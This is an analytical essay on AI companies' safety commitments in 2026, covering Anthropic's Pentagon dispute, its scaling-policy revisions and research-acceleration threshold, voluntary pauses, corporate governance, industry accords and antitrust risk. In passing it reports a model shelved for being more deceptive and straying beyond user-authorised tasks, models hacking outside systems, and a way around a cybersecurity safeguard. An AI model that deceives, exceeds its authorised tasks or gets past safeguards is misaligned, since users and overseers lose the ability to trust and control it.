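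Blacklisting is much more powerful because it also affects the company's dealings with others. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Taken literally, Hegseth's first announcement would have gone further and stopped Amazon and Google, which are military contractors, from selling Anthropic the computing power it runs on. Judge Lin ruled that he had no authority to order this. As the law blog Notice & Comment pointed out, the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, but it chose a rarely used security law.

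Suppose a company would give up at most $300 million to keep an exclusion. It would keep the exclusion even if that meant losing a $200 million agreement. But if refusing also carried a 20% chance of a blacklisting that would cost $2 billion, the expected cost would rise by $400 million to $600 million, and the company would give in. The appeals ruling raises the chance of being blacklisted for every contractor, including those that have never had a dispute with the Pentagon.

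The government might be able to override a company's refusal by compulsion. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers, but it is uncertain whether the act could force a company to supply a model on terms the company rejects, or to retrain one. Hegseth threatened to use the act but didn't. Lin noted that the threat undermined Hegseth's claim, made days later, that Anthropic was a danger, because in making the threat he had treated the company as essential to national security. If the government did compel a company, the company's product would serve a use that the company still opposed.

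The government can also use export controls to stop a company from supplying a product. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. It understood that officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view. The law firm described the order as the first known American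 use of export controls in this way.

The June order imposed a limit that Anthropic thought unnecessary, fifteen weeks after the government had punished the company for placing too many limits on its product. The two actions are consistent if the principle is that the government decides which limits apply. The order shows that a state can block dangerous AI from the market within hours, without the company's agreement. But the company doesn't control which dangers the state acts on, or for how long.

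### Why Anthropic held out and Google didn't

| Question | Google, 2018–2025 | OpenAI, until January 2024 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did refusing cost? | Little at first, but potentially a growing share of large defence contracts | Military sales it had barely begun to seek | A $200 million agreement, other government business and a long legal fight |
| Were rivals bound? | No. Palantir and others took over the work on Maven | No | No. Competitors replaced it within months |
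| Who could notice a breach? | Employees, and reporters who obtained contracts | OpenAI, and outsiders if a military customer became known | Hardly anyone outside the military |
| What did a breach cost? | Protests and resignations, which mattered less over time | Some bad publicity | Probably the trust of staff and customers, if it became known |
| Who could change the promise? | Management | Management | Management, unless the government compels it |

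Three of the five answers are much the same for Google and Anthropic, so they probably aren't the explanation. One difference is how much each company refused. Google's list cast doubt on a whole field of business, and its managers had to consider the list whenever a defence contract came up. Anthropic had already accepted nearly all military work, and keeping its last two exclusions required only one decision, though an expensive one.

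Staff pressure helped both refusals at the start. Google's employees pushed the company into its refusal, but by 2024 Google was willing to dismiss protesters, and nothing else held it to its promise. Anthropic's managers seem to have believed in the exclusions themselves. They had also recruited people by appealing to the company's principles, so giving way in public would have been embarrassing at the very least. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

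Conviction can't fully explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon, because it had dropped its pledge to pause development two days earlier, on 24 February. Keeping the pledge threatened the company's main business, while keeping the exclusions risked a small part of its sales, at least until Hegseth widened the threat. By then Amodei had publicly refused, and backing down would have shown every other customer that threats worked.

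The change of administration affected both companies. The new president wanted technology firms to cooperate more closely with the military, and Google dropped its list soon after he took office. Anthropic's exclusions had been in its military terms since the previous administration, and the Pentagon kept giving the company security approvals until the autumn of 2025 without treating the exclusions as a risk. They began to hurt Anthropic when its customer's policy changed, which a company can't control when it makes a promise.

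Anthropic's refusal has lasted a little over nine months since the ultimatum, far less time than Google's list, but under much greater pressure. Its refusal on autonomous weapons could also end without any pressure, because Anthropic based it on what Claude could do reliably, much as Axon based its refusal on the accuracy of face recognition, and the models are improving quickly. Its refusal on surveillance rests on a gap in the law, and would be easier to give up if Congress closed that gap.

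## AI companies' promises to stop at dangerous capabilities

Two days before it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause at a threshold of dangerous capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also made threshold pledges, but each has left itself a way to avoid keeping them.

In a threshold pledge, a company tests its models for a dangerous ability, decides what level is too dangerous, lists the safeguards it must have before a model reaches that level, and promises to stop training or withhold the model if they aren't ready. One of Anthropic's danger levels is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The safeguards for that level include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, and protection against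 thieves copying the model.

Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025, before it was sure any of its models had reached the level. The pledge worked as intended here, because the prospect of holding back a model made the company prepare in time. Anthropic also credits the policy with pushing it to build more accurate classifiers. But a company can weaken a pledge by changing any of its four parts, and Anthropic has changed all four.

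### Nine versions in three years

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, lists these main changes to the policy.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Introduced the pause pledge |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a written case that a model is far enough from danger. Stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards for a model that can copy itself and adapt on its own. Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
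| 2.1, March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two. Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from its security standard |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the pause pledge and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold |
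| 3.2, April 2026 | Gave the trust that elects most of the board more say over outside reviews |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again and cut the number of employees entitled to see the full risk report |

Not every change weakened the policy. The May 2026 revision made the threshold stricter in one way and looser in another. The threshold now covers weapons about as destructive as the covid pandemic, whereas before it covered only far more destructive ones. But a model now has to be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, when previously it only had to help a team significantly. An outsider can't easily tell whether a model would now cross the threshold earlier or later than before.

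Anthropic sorted its safeguards into numbered safety levels. It defined the second and third in detail but left the fourth and later ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in as the technology developed. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. Less than two months later it switched on the third level's safeguards. When it dropped the pause pledge in February 2026, the higher levels were still largely undefined, so nobody could have said exactly what Anthropic had to do to avoid a pause.

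In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. A reader who read only the summary would have thought the pledge was firm.

### From holding back by default to carrying on by default

Both versions of Anthropic's pledge required it to hold back unless a rival's behaviour excused it from doing so. The first version allowed this exception only in an extreme emergency. In 2024, Anthropic widened it to cover any rival about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

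Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reversed this by allowing Anthropic to continue unless one of the situations below applies. Version 3.4 keeps the same list. A "highly capable" model here means one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
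| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The rewrite also changed what Anthropic must do when the evidence is unclear. Since 2024 it had been required to apply safeguards unless it had a good argument that a model was far from danger. Now it has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, so it can carry on when that evidence is unclear. Suppose four rivals are about to build a highly capable model, and for each one Anthropic has an independent 70% chance of finding strong evidence of good safeguards. It would have that evidence for all four only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic has not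 promised to delay in a close race if even one rival is careless or secretive.

Anthropic kept some commitments that don't depend on what rivals do. It says it will maintain or improve the safeguards it switched on in 2025, publish a risk report every three to six months, and set itself public goals for safety. It also made it harder to justify going ahead by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose. To do so, it needs approval from both its board and the trust, and it must publish what it has done to press for regulation.

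Anthropic turned the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that can automate research, it recommends security strong enough to stop well-resourced thieves and controls that even a company's chief executive can't get around. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. These measures are useful, but Anthropic could complete them all and still fall short of what it thinks safety requires.

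### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic said it rewrote its policy partly because its tests were ambiguous. Slower studies hadn't resolved the ambiguity, since more powerful models had already appeared by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to achieve the later safeguards alone. It could have defined them so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy. Finally, it blamed the political climate, saying the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

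The best argument for replacing the pledge with risk reports and public goals is that it removes the company's incentive to avoid declaring that a threshold has been crossed. Williams and Freund concluded that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. But they noted that the reports and goals still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

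A critic can accept all this and still think Anthropic gave up too much. It could have promised a pause of fixed length, such as three months, which would have been far less of a burden than an open-ended one and given the company less reason to avoid declaring that it had crossed a threshold. Dropping the pledge before reaching the higher levels was more honest than breaking it later would have been, but it also means nobody will see whether the company would have kept its word.

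Anthropic's business has made critics more suspicious. Mowshowitz (2026) examined the company's filing for its stock market listing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He concluded that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't, and that it won't slow down alone. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, reported that the listing on 19 November raised a record sum of more than $81 billion. A public statement criticising the company's risk-taking had appeared the day before, and by 24 November more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed it. Hiscott and Hendrycks were not neutral, because their own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement. Still, Anthropic will find it harder to stop automating research now that it has told investors its future depends on it.

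### The threshold that moved and was then reached

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is the best test of these arguments. Anthropic worries about this capability because AI that improves itself could bring on every other danger much faster than people could prepare.

Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the progress of AI systems, not its researchers' productivity. In July it revised the definition again. The threshold is now crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It is also crossed if Anthropic sees AI progress double, or expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include automated research, and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

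Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency with which it is used each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain. Fitting two years of that progress into one would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The July revision also excluded acceleration that only offsets a slowdown from other causes. If other sources of improvement were running out and AI kept progress steady when it would otherwise have halved, the threshold would not count as crossed, even though progress was twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic's reason was that such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The distinction is sensible, but it can only make the threshold harder to reach.

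The new definition took effect on 8 July. METR, the evaluator that helped develop the original policy, later used private company data to examine the models Anthropic had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic had reported in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures.

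In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 means a gain of about 76 times a year (9^1.97), compared with 81 times for a factor of 2. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell those numbers apart. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of only 0.2, there would be about a 44% chance that the true figure was 2 or more. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's wider report as showing that the company had crossed it by November. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the public version of the report.

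Anthropic's own statements then changed within about two weeks. On 26 October it told investors that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In an amended filing on 2 November it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. According to a document dated 9 November, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold by itself, though the company called that assessment uncertain.

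Anthropic dropped the pause pledge eight and a half months before it declared this threshold reached. Under the old policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have required safeguards that Anthropic thought it might be unable to achieve alone. Without them, it would have had to stop or invoke the competitor clause. Anthropic could have argued that the old threshold applied to individual models and that none had crossed it. But no AI company has publicly come closer than this to the situation that a pause pledge is for.

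The declaration is also some evidence for the argument about incentives. Anthropic relied on a forecast to announce that it had reached a threshold, and it might well have waited for clearer evidence if the announcement had required a pause. But Anthropic made the announcement in a filing to investors, who can sue a company for leaving out important facts, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The threat of lawsuits may have encouraged candour as much as the new policy did.

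Under Anthropic's current policy, reaching the threshold alone doesn't require a delay. The company promised to delay if it had clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that all its close rivals were safe, and it has not claimed to have either.

### What outside reviewers can see

A declaration based on a forecast is especially hard for outsiders to check. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a good reason if the evidence would reveal how to automate research, but the redactions prevent readers from judging the forecast for themselves. METR could at least say when redactions affected its conclusions.

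Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under different terms. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also criticised the company's first risk report, from February, concluding that it did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Outside reviewers can therefore embarrass Anthropic, but they can't make the company do anything.

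Anthropic doesn't always notice its own lapses either. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that it took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, the area where its safeguards are most developed. If Anthropic can miss a gap there for most of a year, outsiders are unlikely to catch a subtler breach elsewhere. However, outsiders know about this gap because Anthropic's policy requires it to report such lapses.

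### How other companies' clauses work

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also made their pledges depend on what rivals do. The wording below comes from the versions they published in 2025.

| Company | Operative words | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" | Weaker safeguards, after OpenAI has confirmed that the danger has changed and announced the adjustment. It said it would still be more protective than the rival |
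| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Not applying the protocols, if other developers don't adopt something similar |
| Meta, February 2025 | The highest danger level covers a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Treating a model as less dangerous if a rival's model could do the same harm |

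OpenAI's clause is the most restrictive because the company must announce when it uses the clause and maintain a minimum level of safeguards. Google DeepMind's clause has no such minimum. Meta's is the hardest to notice because Meta doesn't have to waive anything. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model first, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the catastrophe, so the promise to stop may not apply.

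A competitor clause can work as a threat to resume racing only if rivals know what would trigger it. These companies have not agreed on what counts as comparable safeguards, so each can decide that a rival has already fallen short. One company's weaker safeguards then give the next an excuse to weaken its own, even if neither intended to start a race.

The Future of Life Institute reported in its July 2026 AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pledges. For the index, outside experts grade companies on their published documents and questionnaire answers. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary promises fail. But anyone can check this finding by comparing old and new versions of the documents, and Anthropic's change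 log confirms it for that company. The method reveals less about what companies do in private. A company can weaken its written pledges while becoming more careful in practice, as some events of 2026 suggest.

### Models that companies held back anyway

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Limiting access was a real sacrifice, but it did not last long. By June the company was supplying two successors, one of which, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that stopped it from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks.

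OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. Customers don't want a model like that, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold it back. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

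Anthropic's announcement of 30 November went further. Amodei described several steps, none of which the company's policy required:

| Step | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks | Other research, which continues |
| Wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable | Safety research, and everything after the 14 days |
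| Stop general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Models already on sale, limited releases and use inside the company |

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, expects the six-week delay in pretraining to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. Researchers can use the time to find better methods, so the delayed training run may produce a more capable model than one started in November.

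Anthropic's 14-day wait more directly addresses the danger of AI speeding up AI research. If Anthropic finishes a new frontier model every ten weeks, its capability researchers will have to use the previous one for a fifth of that time. The wait would matter more if new models arrived faster, which is when extra time would be most useful. But Anthropic described the wait as an experiment, so it may not last.

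The halt to general releases probably costs Anthropic the most in sales. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so it gave up little at first. The halt also does not address the threshold Anthropic had just reached, because a model can speed up research inside the company without going on sale.

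### Is restraint without a promise more durable?

The pauses of 2026 might suggest that promises don't matter much. Anthropic never publicly paused training while its pause pledge was in force, but it delayed training after dropping the pledge. Managers who believe a danger is real can act without a rule, and they can choose when and how to pause to do the most good.

A voluntary pause lasts only as long as managers keep choosing it. If sales fall or a rival takes the lead, they can resume development without breaking their word. A company that has promised to stop until it meets a stated condition has to meet the condition or openly change the promise before resuming. Such a promise makes a pause harder to end, though it also gives the company a reason not to start one.

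A pledge could make a company less likely to pause but more likely to stay paused once it does. As a rough example, suppose a company without a pledge has a 60% chance of pausing when a danger appears and, if it does, an 80% chance each month of staying paused. A company with a pledge has only a 40% chance of admitting that the pledge's condition applies, but then a 95% chance each month of staying paused.

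| | No pledge | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a pause starts | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that it starts and lasts one month | 48% | 38% |
| Chance that it starts and lasts six months | 16% | 29% |

These numbers are invented, but companies without pledges may plausibly pause more often and for less time than companies with them. The 2026 pauses fit the pattern for companies without pledges, since all were short or had only just begun. No frontier developer has publicly made a long pause under a pledge, so we can't test whether companies with pledges pause for longer.

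A short pause is enough to fix a faulty model or improve a filter, but not to develop safeguards that need years of work or an international agreement. Anthropic thinks some safeguards for highly capable AI need collective action. For dangers that require such safeguards, restraint that managers can end at any time is probably too fragile. Anthropic's pledge was also probably too fragile, because the company's board could rewrite it before it applied.

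Anthropic may turn some of its recent restraint into promises. Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise these steps over time, and the company has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A promise to keep the 14-day wait, or to lengthen it as research speeds up, would be far narrower than the old pause pledge. Embedded evaluators could also check it more easily than a promise to stop at a danger level that nobody can measure precisely.

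| Question | Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023–2026 | Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Delays and withheld models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did refusing cost? | Little until a threshold was reached, then possibly the company's place among the leaders | Money and staff for safeguards and reports | Some sales and training time, though Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay |
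| Were rivals bound? | No, and a reckless rival could release Anthropic from the pledge | No, and Anthropic promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful | No |
| Who could notice a breach? | Anthropic's employees, and outsiders who compared its reports with its policy | The same people, plus reviewers who may see more than they can publish | Anyone, for a release; employees and embedded evaluators, for training |
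| What did a breach cost? | Probably the trust of staff and the public, but nobody found out | Criticism from reviewers and a poor record against its own goals | Very little, because the companies kept the right to resume |
| Who could change the promise? | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, after consulting the trust | Management |

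## Can company structure or law hold a company to its refusal?

Anthropic's pause pledge was a weak commitment because Anthropic could rewrite it. A promise should last longer if somebody else, such as a separate governing body, the staff, rivals or a government, can stop the company from breaking or repealing it. By December 2026 AI companies had arrangements of all these kinds, but most of the arrangements protected something other than a particular promise.

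### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit, the interests of other people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a stock market listing, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

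Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over this duty, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), so 2% was then about $19 billion. The November listing lowered the threshold to $2 million, which made it far easier to sue. Winning is still hard, because directors are protected if they had no conflict of interest, informed themselves and made a choice that some sensible person could approve. Almost any decision about a pause would meet the last of these conditions, so a suit would probably succeed only if the directors had a conflict of interest or had not informed themselves.

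The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the trust had four of its five trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the head of a national security think tank. But the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop a model's release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

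For part of 2026, the trust lacked a working majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), notes that one of the trust's four board seats fell vacant in May and was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

The seven founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything except the trust's board seats. If most of them can't agree, it follows the split among public shareholders. It disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days. After that, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow down a hostile takeover, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

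It is less clear what happens if the founders and the trust disagree. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation, but the trust agreement was still unpublished. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the trust with the help of employees, who have their own special voting shares.

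All this protects managers who want to keep a costly refusal against shareholders who want to drop it, which matters now that anyone can buy the shares. But it doesn't oblige the managers to refuse anything. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and the board only had to consult it. Outsiders don't know whether any trustee objected.

### OpenAI's board and its promise to help a rival

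OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The charter described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years, and left the details to later agreements.

OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is, and no rival can sue if OpenAI judges wrongly. By early 2026, someone who trusted Anthropic and accepted Amodei's forecast of a year or two could have argued that Anthropic met both conditions, but OpenAI kept competing.

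A nonprofit board was supposed to hold OpenAI to its mission. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him left. Fortune (2026) says that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and that the firing was reportedly in part about safety. People still dispute the reasons, so this wasn't a clear test of whether a board can enforce a safety decision. But although the board had full legal authority, it couldn't use it against the staff and investors together.

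OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, formally in control of the business. The foundation owns about a quarter of the business and can appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, and on safety questions the business's directors may consider only the mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated these terms, so officials outside the company have some basis for objecting if it ignores them. But nearly everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the board of the business, and nobody received a right under the announced terms to enforce OpenAI's promise to assist a rival.

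Fortune compares the old OpenAI structure with that of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which had an independent board that its owner, Unilever, couldn't easily remove. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Seven American states then sold almost $1 billion of pension fund investments. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, which kept selling the ice cream. The board had not withdrawn its refusal, but Unilever controlled the assets and bypassed the refusal by selling them.

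### Staff who can object

Employees can do a lot to enforce a company's promise, but only if they agree with it. Google's staff pushed the company out of Project Maven. OpenAI's staff defeated their board, though many of them also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that the board's decision had put at risk.

Staff can also report breaches that outsiders can't see. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gives its employees an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its safety policy and has an outside party check its main procedures once a year. California law now requires large AI developers to have an anonymous channel. It also protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they take their concerns to the authorities.

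Internal warnings don't help if managers ignore them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees instead signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter asked for new rules but didn't threaten any action if companies broke existing promises.

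### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks developers of frontier models for four layers of control:

| Layer | Who does the work | What they check |
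|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's developers | What models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Whether those controls work and somebody fixes the problems |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator | Whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | The reports from everyone above |

The accord has no penalties and creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

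The accord doesn't commit companies to refuse anything. It sets no limits that models must stay within, so a developer could have all four layers in excellent order and still release a dangerous model. The chemical industry's certification had a similar gap, since auditors checked members' management systems and not their emissions. Still, if an outside evaluator finds a problem and the board committee reads about it, the directors will struggle to claim later that they didn't know.

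The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The call set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web. Google and Meta, which had signed the White House accord, didn't sign, and neither did the American or Chinese government. A company that broke either agreement would risk some embarrassment, and the signatories could let both lapse without repealing anything.

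Companies have made more precise promises outside these agreements. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September it was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether the evaluators have desks and badges.

### Why antitrust law discourages a joint slowdown

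A joint refusal is stronger if each company knows that its rivals will resume when it does. But that kind of understanding between competitors risks violating antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that agree to hold back a product may deprive customers of something competition would have provided.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that on 12 September the companies agreed to slow down, when Amodei published an essay calling for coordination and the heads of rival companies publicly endorsed it. The subscribers say the alleged agreement reduces the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

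The plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement, and courts don't usually infer one from similar behaviour alone. Praising a rival's essay is much less than agreeing on a timetable with that rival. If the companies did agree, a safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. The alleged conspiracy held back a safety technology, whereas an AI slowdown is meant to make a technology safer, but both involve rivals agreeing not to race.

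Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. In a hypothetical case where ten million subscribers each paid $20 a month and a slowdown cut the value of a year's service by 5%, the loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million. Even a small chance of losing that much gives a company's lawyers reason to oppose any clear joint commitment.

Companies have legally safer ways to coordinate. They can ask the government for rules, which the plaintiffs say they don't object to, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Each company can also announce its own policy or help set technical safety standards. Amodei asked for a narrow government waiver for safety conversations, while Altman said that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Both could be right, because sharing test methods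 carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to release a model. A law that imposed the same pause on every company would avoid the antitrust problem, as the Montreal Protocol's limits did for CFC makers.

### State laws that make a framework binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, so a company that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

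However, the company writes the framework and can change it. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The act doesn't require good reasons or stop the company from promising less than before. If Anthropic's pause pledge had been in its statutory framework, Anthropic could still have lawfully dropped it by publishing the change and an explanation, which it did anyway. The law mainly prevents a company from quietly ignoring its promise while leaving the text in place.

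Only the state's attorney general can seek fines under the act, of up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the act by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without the safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Whoever was right, the dispute shows that a vague promise is hard to enforce even after it becomes a legal duty.

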